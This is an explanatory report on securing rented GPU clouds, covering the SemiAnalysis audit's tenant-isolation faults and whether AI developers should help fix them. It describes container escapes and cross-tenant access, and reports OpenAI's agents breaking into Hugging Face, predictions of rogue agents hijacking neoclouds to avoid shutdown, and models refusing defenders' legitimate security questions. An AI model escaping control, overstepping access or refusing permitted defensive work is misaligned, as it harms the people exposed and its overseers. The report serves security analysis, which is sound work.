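# Who should secure rented AI compute: the duties of GPU cloud providers and the role of AI developers

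## Who rents out GPUs and what needs protecting

Many companies train and run their AI models on rented computers. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 25 providers of these computers for *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* and found that some secure them badly. People disagree over who should fix this: the providers, the AI developers whose models can find software flaws, the customers or the state.

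A GPU cloud provider is any company that rents out servers with GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first built to draw images that also suit the arithmetic inside AI models. The biggest providers are the hyperscalers, a few very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell GPU time alongside databases, storage and many other services. Neoclouds do little except rent out GPUs, and CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are among the best known. *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* (Attwood, 2025) similarly defines a neocloud as a company that sells GPU time but no "traditional" cloud computing.

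The industry also has a fringe of brokers, online marketplaces and even venture-capital funds that keep a cluster for the start-ups they back. SemiAnalysis's *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* already described this fringe in October 2024. SemiAnalysis's first industry ratings, in 2025, covered 131 companies of all these types, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*.

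### Where neoclouds came from

Several neoclouds started out in cryptocurrency. CoreWeave began in 2017 as a mining company called Atlantic Crypto, according to the business news site Verdict. When the crypto market cooled, CoreWeave already owned dense racks of GPUs and employed people who knew how to run them. IREN, a smaller rival, is still moving out of bitcoin mining, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* (2026).

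Neoclouds compete with hyperscalers on speed and price. Computer Weekly's *Do neoclouds mean a world where anything is possible?* reports that hyperscalers take years to decide on new GPU clusters, while a neocloud can be ready to move in six months or less. The article relies here on an executive at Kao Data, which leases data-centre space to neoclouds, so it may slightly overstate their advantage. Verdict puts neocloud prices at between a half and a seventh of what hyperscalers charge.

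The newcomers' first customers were model builders who took huge numbers of GPUs for themselves, ran one job for weeks at a time and kept the rest of their work with a hyperscaler, an executive at the storage company Vast Data told Computer Weekly. With only one customer per cluster, a provider needs little isolation inside it. Nebius and others have since built something closer to an ordinary cloud, where many customers share infrastructure and isolation between them matters a great deal. The newcomers' security has probably not caught up. The think tank Atlantic Council (2026) warns that AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of the hyperscalers, and that customers short of chips may put quick access ahead of security.

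Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts neocloud revenue at more than $25 billion in 2025, including $9 billion in the last quarter, more than three times the figure a year earlier. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reported $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*. Neoclouds pay for this growth mostly with borrowed money, as analysts at GlobalData point out in IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026).

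Hyperscalers still own most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures measure ownership, not share of the rental market, and they include Meta, which had no cloud business at the time. Mark Zuckerberg has since said that Meta could "definitely" start renting out capacity, according to The Daily Upside's *Neocloud Competition Heats Up As Nebius’ Market Value Rivals Coreweave’s*. Neoclouds must own less than the remaining 29%, because that remainder also includes Chinese companies' chips, which make up just over 5% of the world total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

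### Who rents from them

AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, are the customers with the most to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At first OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. In 2026 Anthropic turned to neoclouds on a large scale, with deals worth $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and $50 billion with Fluidstack, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). It also agreed to pay $45 billion to rent compute from SpaceX, a competitor that trains its own AI models.

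Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds when their own capacity runs short. Microsoft accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Verdict. Meta has a five-year, $12 billion contract with Nebius.

The leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Start-ups, universities, banks and telecoms companies also rent GPUs, and few have Anthropic's bargaining power.

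The word "provider" can cover several companies. In the Lambda deal, Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that has moved into data centres, is building the Texas site and will run it. Nvidia holds the lease. Lambda buys the chips from Nvidia, which is also one of its investors, and sells the computing capacity to Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal* describes this arrangement, drawing on the Wall Street Journal. Presumably Hut 8 handles physical security and Lambda runs the software that allocates machines, but an outsider would have to read three contracts to find out which company is responsible for a given security measure.

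### Ways of renting

Customers can buy anything from the use of a whole server to a few words of text. *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds* (Gladney, 2026) lists virtual machines, bare metal and "serverless" services, often with few other tools added. Customers who control less of the machine can do less to secure it themselves.

With bare metal, one customer rents whole physical servers, controls the operating system and has root access, which allows it to change anything on that system. The provider keeps control of the network that joins the servers, usually the storage, and the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in each server that lets staff restart or reinstall the machine remotely. The big AI developers prefer this form. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent bare-metal clusters, insist on "zero-trust" rules that require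 every connection to be authenticated, and generally give the provider's staff read-only access to their systems.

A bare-metal customer still depends on the provider to clean the server after the previous customer. Reinstalling the operating system is not always enough, because some network cards are themselves computers. Nvidia's BlueField card has its own processor, memory and copy of Linux, and providers use it to enforce the barriers between customers' networks. Anything an earlier customer planted on the card survives when the server's operating system is reinstalled. By default, the card also treats the server's administrator as trusted. That is reasonable when the administrator works for the owner, but on a rented server the administrator is the customer, so the provider has to change the setting.

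A virtual machine is a simulated computer. The provider uses a program called a hypervisor to divide one physical server into several virtual machines, and each tenant (a customer sharing equipment with others) controls the operating system inside its own. Tenant isolation, the barriers that keep tenants out of each other's machines and data, then depends on the hypervisor as well as the network.

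Containers are lighter than virtual machines. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but all the containers on a machine share one operating system core. The tenant supplies the container and the provider manages everything beneath it. A flaw in the shared core, or in the software that connects containers to the GPU, can let a tenant's program escape onto the host, where other tenants' programs are running. Nanos and colleagues list relying on containers alone to separate tenants as an example of bad design. They consider relying on virtual machines alone less serious but still risky. Their tests showed the value of running the container inside a virtual machine, so that a program that escapes the container must still break out of the virtual machine.

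In a managed cluster, the provider connects many servers and runs the control plane, the software that assigns and manages them. This is usually Kubernetes, which places containers on machines, or Slurm, which works through a queue of jobs. The customer submits work and sets its own staff's permissions. This is convenient, but the customer relies on the provider for a lot. If several tenants share one control plane, one wrong setting can expose all of them.

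Finally, a customer can buy inference, the running of a finished model, by the token (a fragment of a word) instead of renting a machine. The customer sends text to an inference provider and pays for the text that comes back. It controls what it sends, the key to its account and what its own programs do with the answer. What those programs do matters more now that customers use AI agents, which act on a model's output without waiting for a person. An intruder who controls the inference server can write a harmful command into the answer, and a carelessly configured agent will execute it on the customer's computer. The inference provider may itself be a tenant on a neocloud, in which case the customer relies on the barriers of a company it has never dealt with. Some neoclouds also sell tokens themselves, from the same infrastructure they rent out by the hour.

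### Who secures what

Cloud companies and their customers usually divide security work under an arrangement called shared responsibility, in which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what runs on it. The exact division depends on the type of rental.

| Form of rental | The provider secures | The customer secures | What separates tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Building, network, storage, management controllers, cleaning of servers between customers | Operating system and everything that runs on it | Separate servers, with barriers on the shared network and storage |
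| Virtual machine | All of that, plus the host server and the hypervisor | Operating system inside the virtual machine, programs, data | The hypervisor and the network barriers |
| Container | All of that, plus the shared operating system core and the container software | The container's contents, passwords and keys | The container software, unless each container has its own virtual machine |
| Managed cluster | Servers, control plane, monitoring, most updates | Jobs, staff accounts, data, access settings | Separate servers or control planes, where the provider supplies them |
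| Inference by the token | Everything up to and including the running model | Text sent, account key, use of the answers | The inference provider's software and whatever cloud lies beneath it |

This split is typical, but a large customer can negotiate to move items from one column to another. It is often unclear who should update the GPU's driver software, since a tenant with root access can install updates but may expect the provider to do it.

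The arrangement works best when each side can check on the other, but customers mostly cannot check on providers. The Atlantic Council points out that cloud providers do not routinely disclose flaws in their own services when the customer doesn't need to do anything to fix them. A customer can look up software versions and test some network settings from inside a rented machine, but it cannot see how the provider wipes servers or which of the provider's employees hold a key that opens all of them.

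### What an intruder can take

Three different things sit on these machines, and their loss hurts different people.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They have to be on the rented servers for the model to run there. Training data, unpublished research methods and the settings that developers use to adapt a model also need protecting. The Atlantic Council judges that all of this is only as secure as the weakest component of the infrastructure. A theft harms the developer first, because a rival or a foreign government gets the result of training the developer paid for. A customer that runs an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, has nothing of this kind to lose unless it has trained the model further.

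Every form of rental puts customers' data and credentials at risk. The data can be anything from a bank's records to the questions its staff type into a chatbot. Credentials are the passwords and access keys that programs use to log in to other systems, so an intruder who steals them can get into those systems too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, they used exposed logins at four or more other services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from Rep. Lieu's office. Most of the damage from such theft falls on the customer, the people whose records it holds, and the companies whose systems its credentials give access to.

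The last thing to protect is the computing power itself. When an intruder takes over a cluster, the tenant loses working time and the provider loses some revenue, which the two could settle between themselves. The intruder can also use the machines to attack others. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, describes a rogue agent (an AI agent that acts on systems outside what its operator authorised) that gets itself running on somebody else's GPUs. He says its developer could then no longer switch it off, and it could go on to hack more hardware. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had the same danger in mind when he appealed in September 2026 for stronger security at neoclouds. Human criminals could use a stolen cluster in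 much the same way. The victims could include a hospital or a power company with no connection to the provider, the tenant or the developer.

Computing power is therefore the asset whose loss mainly harms people who have no contract with anyone involved. Losing weights or data can also harm people outside the rental contract. A bank's customers did not sign the bank's cloud contract, for example. A cyber-capable model is so good at finding and exploiting flaws that its developer restricts access to those abilities, but a thief who copies its weights can run it without the restrictions. Still, when weights or data are at stake, at least one party to the rental has a strong reason of its own to ask for better security. A tenant who rents a few servers for a month has much less reason to pay to protect strangers from what a hijacked cluster might do.

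## The case that providers must secure their own clusters

The simplest view is that providers should secure their clusters because nobody else can. A tenant can update its own operating system, but it cannot reconfigure a network it shares with other customers, replace the control plane or wipe a server before the next customer arrives. Sutskever addressed his appeal first to the neoclouds. According to Asianet Newsable, he asked them to "greatly strengthen their cybersecurity" and asked companies with strong cybersecurity models to help.

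Hardly anyone disputes in writing that providers must secure their own clusters. Nvidia's *Shared Responsibility Model*, its guidance for companies that build clouds from its chips, makes the operator responsible for everything from the building up to the software that assigns customers' jobs to machines. In its own *Shared Responsibility Model*, CoreWeave accepts much the same duty for the infrastructure beneath its services. It also tells customers not to modify the parts of the network it manages, for example by rewriting a server's network rules, so a customer who found a security hole there and tried to close it would be breaking CoreWeave's instructions.

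People who take this view also claim that most of the faults are old and easy to repair. If so, a provider can fix them with ordinary maintenance and has little excuse for waiting until an AI developer or a government steps in. The most detailed public evidence comes from the SemiAnalysis audit.

### How SemiAnalysis tested the clusters

SemiAnalysis rates GPU clouds under the name ClusterMAX. According to its *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*, it assesses providers in ten areas, including security, and sorts them into tiers that run from Platinum, Gold, Silver and Bronze down to Underperforming. In the two rounds of 2025, the hands-on security tests were mostly basic checks that software was up to date. For the third round, from April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues carried out full security audits free of charge. They tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and looked more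 lightly at many other companies that rent out single machines.

The first check covered software versions. A known vulnerability is a published software flaw, usually with a fix and a CVE number that identifies it in a public catalogue. SemiAnalysis gathers the manufacturers' security bulletins every day and works out the oldest safe version of each program. A customer can run its free tool inside a rented machine to compare the installed versions with those versions.

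A version check can't detect bad configuration, so the team also explored each cluster as a curious customer might, looking for other people's machines, storage and dashboards. They interviewed providers and their customers about things no tenant can observe, such as how a provider installs operating systems or updates firmware (software built into hardware). When they found something dangerous, they built a demonstration for the provider. They demonstrated the most serious fault between two tenant accounts of their own, so the test didn't touch real customers' machines.

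Nanos and colleagues used only publicly known flaws, some more than three years old. They needed just the public descriptions, their own experience with the same systems, ordinary administrators' tools and some help from AI models, which often refused their requests.

In many cases they could see only information about other tenants, such as the names of their machines and projects. At some providers they could read another tenant's data, including traffic on public inference services. In one case they could run commands inside another tenant's environment. The customers whose information was exposed included banks, telecoms companies, universities, research institutions, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies.

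Nanos and colleagues describe seeing logs and performance figures from the intelligence agency's machines but do not claim to have seen its files, so the exposure may have been less serious than it sounds. Even so, the agency presumably does not want a stranger to know how busy its GPUs are. The provider fixed the vulnerability within a week, and the team checked the fix.

SemiAnalysis gave every provider 90 days to fix the problems before it published anything. Some were slow or did not reply, and a few were confrontational. In those cases SemiAnalysis told the provider's customers, prospective customers and investors what it had found. This seems to have worked, since by the end of August every provider had either confirmed a fix in writing or passed a second test.

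### The faults and their repairs

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake is enough to expose one tenant to another. Six such weaknesses account for most of what they describe.

Some providers run one Kubernetes control plane for all their customers. Each tenant gets a namespace, a labelled section of the cluster, but all tenants share the same scheduler and database. A program that escapes from one section may then reach the others. Providers can fix this by giving each tenant its own control plane. CoreWeave used to sell shared clusters but stopped a couple of years before *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) described the change. Nvidia's *Workload Isolation* now rules out sharing a cluster between tenants who can send commands to its control plane. It allows several control planes to run as virtual machines on the same physical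 servers, so a provider can separate its customers' control planes without buying extra servers for each one.

Missing network partitions were another common problem. GPU servers usually communicate over a very fast private network, often InfiniBand. The operator divides this network with partition keys, numbers that determine which machines can communicate, and sets other keys that stop tenants from changing the network's configuration. One provider had created a private partition for its test customer but left the default partition on. The team could use its rented machines to list 532 machine names and endpoints, some belonging to other customers. The team stopped there and told the provider to delete the default partition and change the key that protects the network's directory.

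A different provider had put the test machines in two partitions, a private one and the default one that holds every machine on the network. It had also left out the key that protects the configuration. The team could see 80 machines on the network, but its own four could not reach each other in a standard connection test. The provider had to correct the settings before the performance tests could run. A customer would have noticed this mistake quickly because it broke the service, but could have rented the other cluster for a year without discovering the mistake with the 532 names, which broke nothing.

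Nvidia, which makes the equipment, deserves some of the blame for the InfiniBand faults. Patel and colleagues complained in 2025 that the company had published little about these keys and that few people in the industry understood them. They urged Nvidia to publish proper instructions.

Monitoring was another weakness. Providers give customers a dashboard that graphs how their machines are doing, using figures from a separate store of records. At one provider, the dashboard at first showed the team another customer's machine by mistake. After the provider corrected the display, the team found that the dashboard was fetching its figures with a key that could read every tenant's records. Customers were separated only by which graphs the dashboard drew. With that key, the team could see tenants' GPU use, project names, the number of requests to inference services and firewall readings, as well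 as the customers of companies that were reselling the provider's GPUs. Providers can fix this by issuing each tenant a separate key that can read only that tenant's records, and by keeping their own internal logs somewhere else.

The audit also gave an example of why containers are a weak barrier between tenants. In 2025 the security company Wiz publicised a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the program that connects containers to the GPU. Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8. In 2026 several providers were still running older versions, and the team's test program escaped its container and took full control of the virtual machine around it. The team did not try to break out of the virtual machine.

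Updating the toolkit fixes that flaw, but there will be others. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers were publishing new ways to escape containers every month, and that one found by Wiz in September 2024 had affected more than 35% of environments. The lasting fix is to run each container in its own virtual machine, or to give each tenant dedicated servers.

Management hardware is a security risk when tenants can reach it. Some providers had left open the network that connects the servers' baseboard management controllers. *Security and Identity Management* requires Nvidia's cloud partners to put these controllers on a restricted network that staff can enter only through one specially protected server. The BlueField network card contains its own computer, and a tenant who gets into it can tamper with the barriers between customers. The team checked only a handful of providers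 for a private link between the rented server and the card's computer, and found at least one machine where the link was open. The operator can close it by switching the card to the mode that Nvidia calls zero-trust.

Finally, some providers cannot rebuild servers automatically, so they pass machines from one tenant to the next mostly unchanged. Nvidia requires its partners to erase the drives between tenants, clear the GPU's memory, and reset the security chip and the basic software that starts the computer. Nanos and colleagues would also reinstall the network card's software.

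### One cluster where the faults added up

One provider had built a shared cluster with the open-source version of vCluster, a program that gives each tenant what looks like its own Kubernetes cluster. Its makers advise providers to keep each tenant on private servers, but this provider put several tenants on the same servers. Nanos and colleagues noticed because they could see the names of other tenants' sections of the cluster and details of the physical machines. They could also tell that the provider was reusing machines without reinstalling them.

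So far the cluster had leaked little of value. But the software on it was more than two years out of date, including the Nvidia program that manages the GPUs. The provider had not properly enforced the Kubernetes rule that blocks traffic between programs unless somebody has allowed it. And anyone on the internet could reach the program the cluster uses to manage each server, though only the provider should have been able to.

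Together these faults gave one tenant three possible ways to get another's credentials and run commands in that tenant's environment. The team built a demonstration of one of them in an afternoon. The provider then set up a second tenant account so the team could safely show that it worked.

One of the other tenants on this cluster was a prominent inference provider that sold access to open-weight models, partly through the OpenRouter marketplace. Its customers had no contract with the neocloud and probably did not know which neocloud the provider used. Yet every tenant on the cluster could have read what those customers sent, and an intruder who took over the servers could have altered the answers they received.

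The provider fixed the problem mainly by installing a modern version of vCluster and following its makers' recommendations, which took a few months and several reminders from SemiAnalysis. vCluster (2026) has advertised that ClusterMAX names its product as a security requirement. This provider was already using that product, so a buyer who asked only which software the cloud ran would have been satisfied.

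The case partly supports the claim that the faults are cheap to repair. Upgrading a program, deleting a default partition or replacing a key costs little, but redesign costs more. A provider that moves a small tenant onto private servers may leave GPUs idle that it could have rented to someone else, and a provider that rebuilds every machine between customers has to write and maintain the software to do it. Nanos and colleagues concede that repairing a bad design sometimes takes money as well as time. Skill is also a constraint. In 2025 Patel and colleagues saw only CoreWeave and four of the big general clouds (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) using the computers in their network cards to separate tenants, and thought the other GPU clouds lacked the technical ability.

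### What providers would have to do

The first duty is to patch continuously. Only a handful of the audited providers had an automated system that watches for security bulletins, and most of the rest updated their software monthly or less often. Nanos and colleagues consider this too slow. They argue that attackers read about a new flaw on the same day as defenders, and that open-weight AI models make it "trivial" to turn a published description into an attack.

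Their experience only partly supports this. They wrote most of their demonstrations by hand or with help from open-weight models, which sometimes refused or produced code that did not work. They also did not find a clear rise in the number of published flaws in PyTorch, Kubernetes or Docker, three open-source programs that are common on these clusters. They did find a rise for Nvidia's and AMD's AI software, but thought the most likely reason was that people were using and changing it more.

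The case for better patching doesn't depend on the AI argument, though. A provider that updated everything once a month would not be running two-year-old software. If the providers had kept to even the slow monthly schedule that Nanos and colleagues criticise, many of the faults in the audit would have disappeared.

A provider has to decide which patches are important enough to justify interrupting a customer. Nvidia tells its partners to classify a flaw as critical based on the scoring system in the service agreement or on agreed criteria, such as evidence that attackers are already using it. How urgently a provider repairs one can therefore depend partly on a contract that most of the people at risk have never seen.

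Providers should also join the chip makers' early-warning programmes. Nvidia tells members of its programme about flaws before the public, on condition that they keep them secret, so that they can have the update ready on the day a flaw is published. Vultr, a cloud company in ClusterMAX's Silver tier, joined after SemiAnalysis recommended it. SemiAnalysis reports that Vultr then approached AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and that this seems to have prompted AMD to set up a similar programme.

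Such programmes may be losing some of their value. If one researcher finds a flaw with a new AI model, others with the same model have probably found it too, in which case secrecy protects nobody. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has called handling such flaws on private lists a waste of time. Nanos and colleagues report his view with some sympathy in the same article that recommends Nvidia's programme. Joining is still sensible because it gives the provider a head start on any flaw that Nvidia finds first, but the provider also needs to be able to patch quickly once a flaw is public.

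The next duty is to leave no single point of failure, so that no one mistake or stolen key exposes everyone. This applies to the provider's staff as much as to its tenants. On one test cluster, a single provider key gave full control of every machine without a password. Nanos and colleagues also object to systems that let a provider's employees open tenants' logs without permission. Nvidia asks its partners to give each administrator only the access the job requires, to require a second proof of identity at login, and to keep records of security-relevant actions for at least 30 days.

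Providers should also rebuild machines between tenants. They can't sensibly leave this to customers, because the outgoing tenant has no reason to care and the incoming one can't see what the previous tenant left behind.

Lastly, providers should pay outsiders who report flaws. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud with a paid bug bounty, Together, which runs it through HackerOne. The others offered at most a contact address. Hyperstack also promises rewards for valid reports, so there are now at least two. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the worst flaws in their clouds, while Nanos and colleagues accuse Amazon and Oracle of being stingy.

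A bounty would catch only some of the faults in the audit. Hyperstack's bounty program excludes the output of automated scans and any problem its staff already know about or plan to fix, so a report that a cluster is running an old driver would probably earn nothing. A working demonstration that one tenant can read another's data should qualify, and that is the kind of fault a provider most needs to hear about.

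Nvidia's partners must also have a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines a company's security controls. Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the smaller neoclouds had neither a SOC 2 report nor ISO 27001, the main international certificate. Nvidia accepts the weaker type of SOC 2 report, which covers only the design of the controls on a single date. This is a reasonable minimum, but an auditor who reads policies and samples records could easily miss a default partition that somebody forgot to delete.

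### Limits of the audit

Nanos and colleagues claim in their audit's title that most neoclouds are bad at security, but they give no count to support "most". They do not name the providers with the serious faults or say how many of the 25 failed each test. They describe in detail one provider with a badly built shared control plane, one with the all-powerful monitoring key and two with faulty InfiniBand settings, and they report that "multiple" providers had the old container software. This evidence shows that serious faults exist at companies with important customers, but it is not enough to work out how likely a given neocloud is to have them.

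The 25 providers were also not a random sample. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) reported tracking 209 GPU cloud providers, so the audit covered about an eighth of them. The 25 had agreed to give a cluster to a company known for publishing criticism, and very careless providers may have chosen not to take part. But a cluster that a provider sets up in a hurry for a tester could be worse than what paying customers get. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

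SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry, and a frightening article about neoclouds is good publicity for its ratings. Patel and colleagues state that no client's payments affect a provider's rating. Somewhat reassuringly, the firm also published results that made its story less alarming, such as its failure to find a general surge in published flaws. But outsiders cannot repeat the work because the firm withheld the names and most of the data.

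Customers can't assume that even hyperscalers keep their software up to date. Microsoft's Azure, which holds a Gold rating, was running an Nvidia driver below the minimum safe version in both environments that Nanos and colleagues tested. It passed four other checks (on CUDA, runc, Docker and the firmware of its network cards) that an unnamed Bronze provider failed completely. An old driver is much less serious than an open route into another customer's data, and they report no such route at Azure.

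Other evidence is limited. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, has said that some "top" neoclouds he spoke to lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. He did not name them. The research firm Omdia (2026) studied the networks of 50 neoclouds and found that 43% were looking for network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because fast-growing companies are always hiring, but it is consistent with Wendell's account.

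### What the providers say

The providers in the audit mostly responded by making the repairs. The company with no configuration key on its InfiniBand network said it had rushed the machines to SemiAnalysis before it finished preparing the cluster. This is a fair point about that cluster, but it also suggests that the company's process let an unfinished cluster reach a user.

Another provider objected to the publicity. SemiAnalysis had tested it in 2025 and later wrote that other customers' machines were visible on its network. In April 2026 the provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword the sentence. They said that engineers had corrected the keys by the end of 2025 and that the wording could hurt the brand. SemiAnalysis corrected the month of the test and kept the finding. The complaint was reasonable if readers took an old fault for a current one. But future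 customers also benefit from knowing about the fault, because they can learn something from it about how the company checks its work.

CoreWeave and Nebius, the best-known neoclouds, have described their security in general terms rather than answering the audit point by point. According to Asianet Newsable, CoreWeave says it builds security into its whole cloud through identity and access controls, Kubernetes and container protection, encryption and network controls. It gives only authorised staff access to its infrastructure, based on their role and need. It also publishes security advisories about its platform and offers audit reports to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, according to its *Trust Center*.

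In September 2026 CoreWeave announced its third ClusterMAX Platinum rating in a row and quoted Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, calling the company "the operational benchmark for the industry". The announcement praises CoreWeave's reliability, performance and early detection of failing GPUs, but contains almost nothing specific about security. Better evidence is that CoreWeave gave up shared Kubernetes clusters years before the audit, which shows that a neocloud can replace an insecure design while growing fast.

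Nebius describes measures that correspond closely to several of the faults. According to its *Security you can rely on*, it gives each customer a private virtual network, separates InfiniBand traffic and isolates each tenant's Kubernetes cluster at the virtual machine level. If these measures work as described, a tenant would have to get past more than a container to reach its neighbours. The network controls also matter because a virtual machine should not be the only barrier on a shared server.

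Both companies have also brought in CrowdStrike, a large security firm. According to CrowdStrike, Nebius customers who already use its Falcon software can extend their existing security policies to the machines they rent, and its arrangement with CoreWeave protects the systems on which customers build, train and run their models. This is useful, but software that monitors a customer's own machines will not necessarily reveal that the provider has left a default partition switched on.

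Outsiders can verify very little of this. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* criticizes cloud providers for operating "without public accountability", and a confidential audit report does not change that for anyone who isn't a customer or close to becoming one.

Jim Higgins, CoreWeave's chief information security officer, says the company has to strengthen its defences while its production systems keep running, as Gayton (2026) reports in *CoreWeave and CrowdStrike rethink AI-native cybersecurity*. Any provider faces this difficulty. Updating a driver or an operating system kernel usually means stopping whatever is running on the machine. A customer halfway through a training run of several weeks will not want the interruption, and on a bare-metal server the provider may need the customer's permission. Some delay therefore results from giving customers what they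 want. Providers have less excuse for delay in changing a network key or a monitoring password, which they can often do without stopping anyone's work.

Neoclouds also have a financial incentive to rush. Nanos argues in theCUBE's *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis* that they cannot make money unless they deliver capacity quickly, and that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic keeps supply short. More than a third of the neoclouds in the Omdia study minimise their liability in their contracts. A provider with such a contract earns money from the day a cluster opens and may owe its customers little if another tenant breaks into their systems, so it can put off even a cheap repair.

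## The case that AI developers should help secure them

In a short post on X in early September 2026, reported by Asianet Newsable, Sutskever called on neoclouds to improve their security and asked companies with strong cybersecurity models to help. He wrote that neoclouds have "limited cybersecurity". He asked for help because he expects AI agents to "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies" the next time they "successfully go rogue".

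He predicted an attempted takeover, not a successful one. In the lines Asianet Newsable quotes, he gave no date or probability, and he did not name the companies he had in mind or say whether they should help for free. He co-founded two AI developers, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, so he knows the developers' position firsthand.

Asianet Newsable quotes only one reply, from Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. "Send them my way," he wrote, adding that he had a lot that could help. His offer doesn't commit any AI developer to anything, and there is no sign of a public reply from OpenAI, Anthropic or a neocloud.

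### Why it might be the developers' job

AI developers have four reasons to help secure GPU clouds: they have the best tools, their models increase the danger, they rent many of the machines, and an attack on one cloud could harm everyone. All four are good reasons to help, but only the danger from developers' own models clearly creates a duty to do so.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model has found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that defenders did not know about) across critical infrastructure. But the neoclouds in the SemiAnalysis audit needed somebody to install updates and correct settings more than they needed a tool to find new flaws.

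A good model could still help a short-staffed provider check every cluster and prepare the repairs. Nanos and colleagues report that Google claims its Chrome team has fully automated finding and fixing bugs. But having a capable model doesn't oblige an AI developer to provide this help for free.

The argument for developers' help is stronger when they keep defenders from using their models' cybersecurity abilities. During the July attack, Hugging Face tried to investigate with models from companies that limit these abilities, and the models blocked its requests. It turned instead to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the security writer Bruce Schneier describes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). Some American companies have special access to the restricted abilities, and Schneier guesses that Hugging Face lacked it because of its French origins.

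The SemiAnalysis testers had similar trouble. Anthropic's Claude Fable rejected even simple questions about published flaws and passed the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which rejected them too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped plan the work and check the results for a while, then began to refuse.

Developers have good reason to restrict these abilities, because criminals would use them too. But a developer that decides who gets the tools takes on some responsibility for the defenders it turns away. It owes them a quick way to prove who they are, especially during an attack, though it doesn't have to give them free usage.

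The danger from developers' own models is a better basis for a duty to help. People who create a risk for others usually have to help reduce it, whether or not they have signed a contract. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an outside company, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admits in *The Defender's Window* that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. According to Fortune (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to give developers clearer obligations to prevent their models from accidentally damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. OpenAI itself writes in its cybersecurity action plan that private innovators have "an important responsibility" to help meet the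 threat.

Joshua Saxe, who started the team at Meta that tests frontier models' hacking abilities, is more optimistic. He argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. If he is right, developers may on balance have helped neoclouds. But an average benefit does little for a company that gets hacked, and the bugs that OpenAI's models have helped to fix don't make up for the servers its agents broke into.

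Saxe also expects governments to turn open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons, and OpenAI and Anthropic bear little responsibility for that. Careless providers share the blame too, since a cluster running two-year-old software is also at risk from human hackers. These points reduce the developers' share of the duty but don't remove it. Developers' first duty is to contain their own agents, which protects every neocloud at once. A developer whose own test environment leaks should fix it before lending engineers to Lambda.

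Developers also create security work for neoclouds. Anthropic's and OpenAI's security programmes are finding new flaws in standard software, as Nanos and colleagues point out, and every neocloud that uses the software has to install each fix before attackers exploit the flaw. The fixes are worth having, but a developer that speeds up the discovery of flaws has some obligation to help the companies that must keep up with the fixes.

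The third reason is commercial. Anthropic's deals with Lambda, Nscale and Fluidstack are worth $130 billion in total, and it could lose model weights or months of work in a break-in at any of them. This makes helping prudent but doesn't create a duty, just as few people would say that a tenant is obliged to secure the landlord's building.

Self-interest also leads developers to help secure the wrong clusters. Nanos and colleagues report that the big developers' security chiefs now take part in contract negotiations for their own clusters, while the worst faults in the audit were on infrastructure shared by many smaller customers. Anthropic has strong reason to care about the Texas site where Lambda will run its models, less reason to care about a shared cluster that Lambda rents to start-ups, and very little reason to care about a neocloud it has never used.

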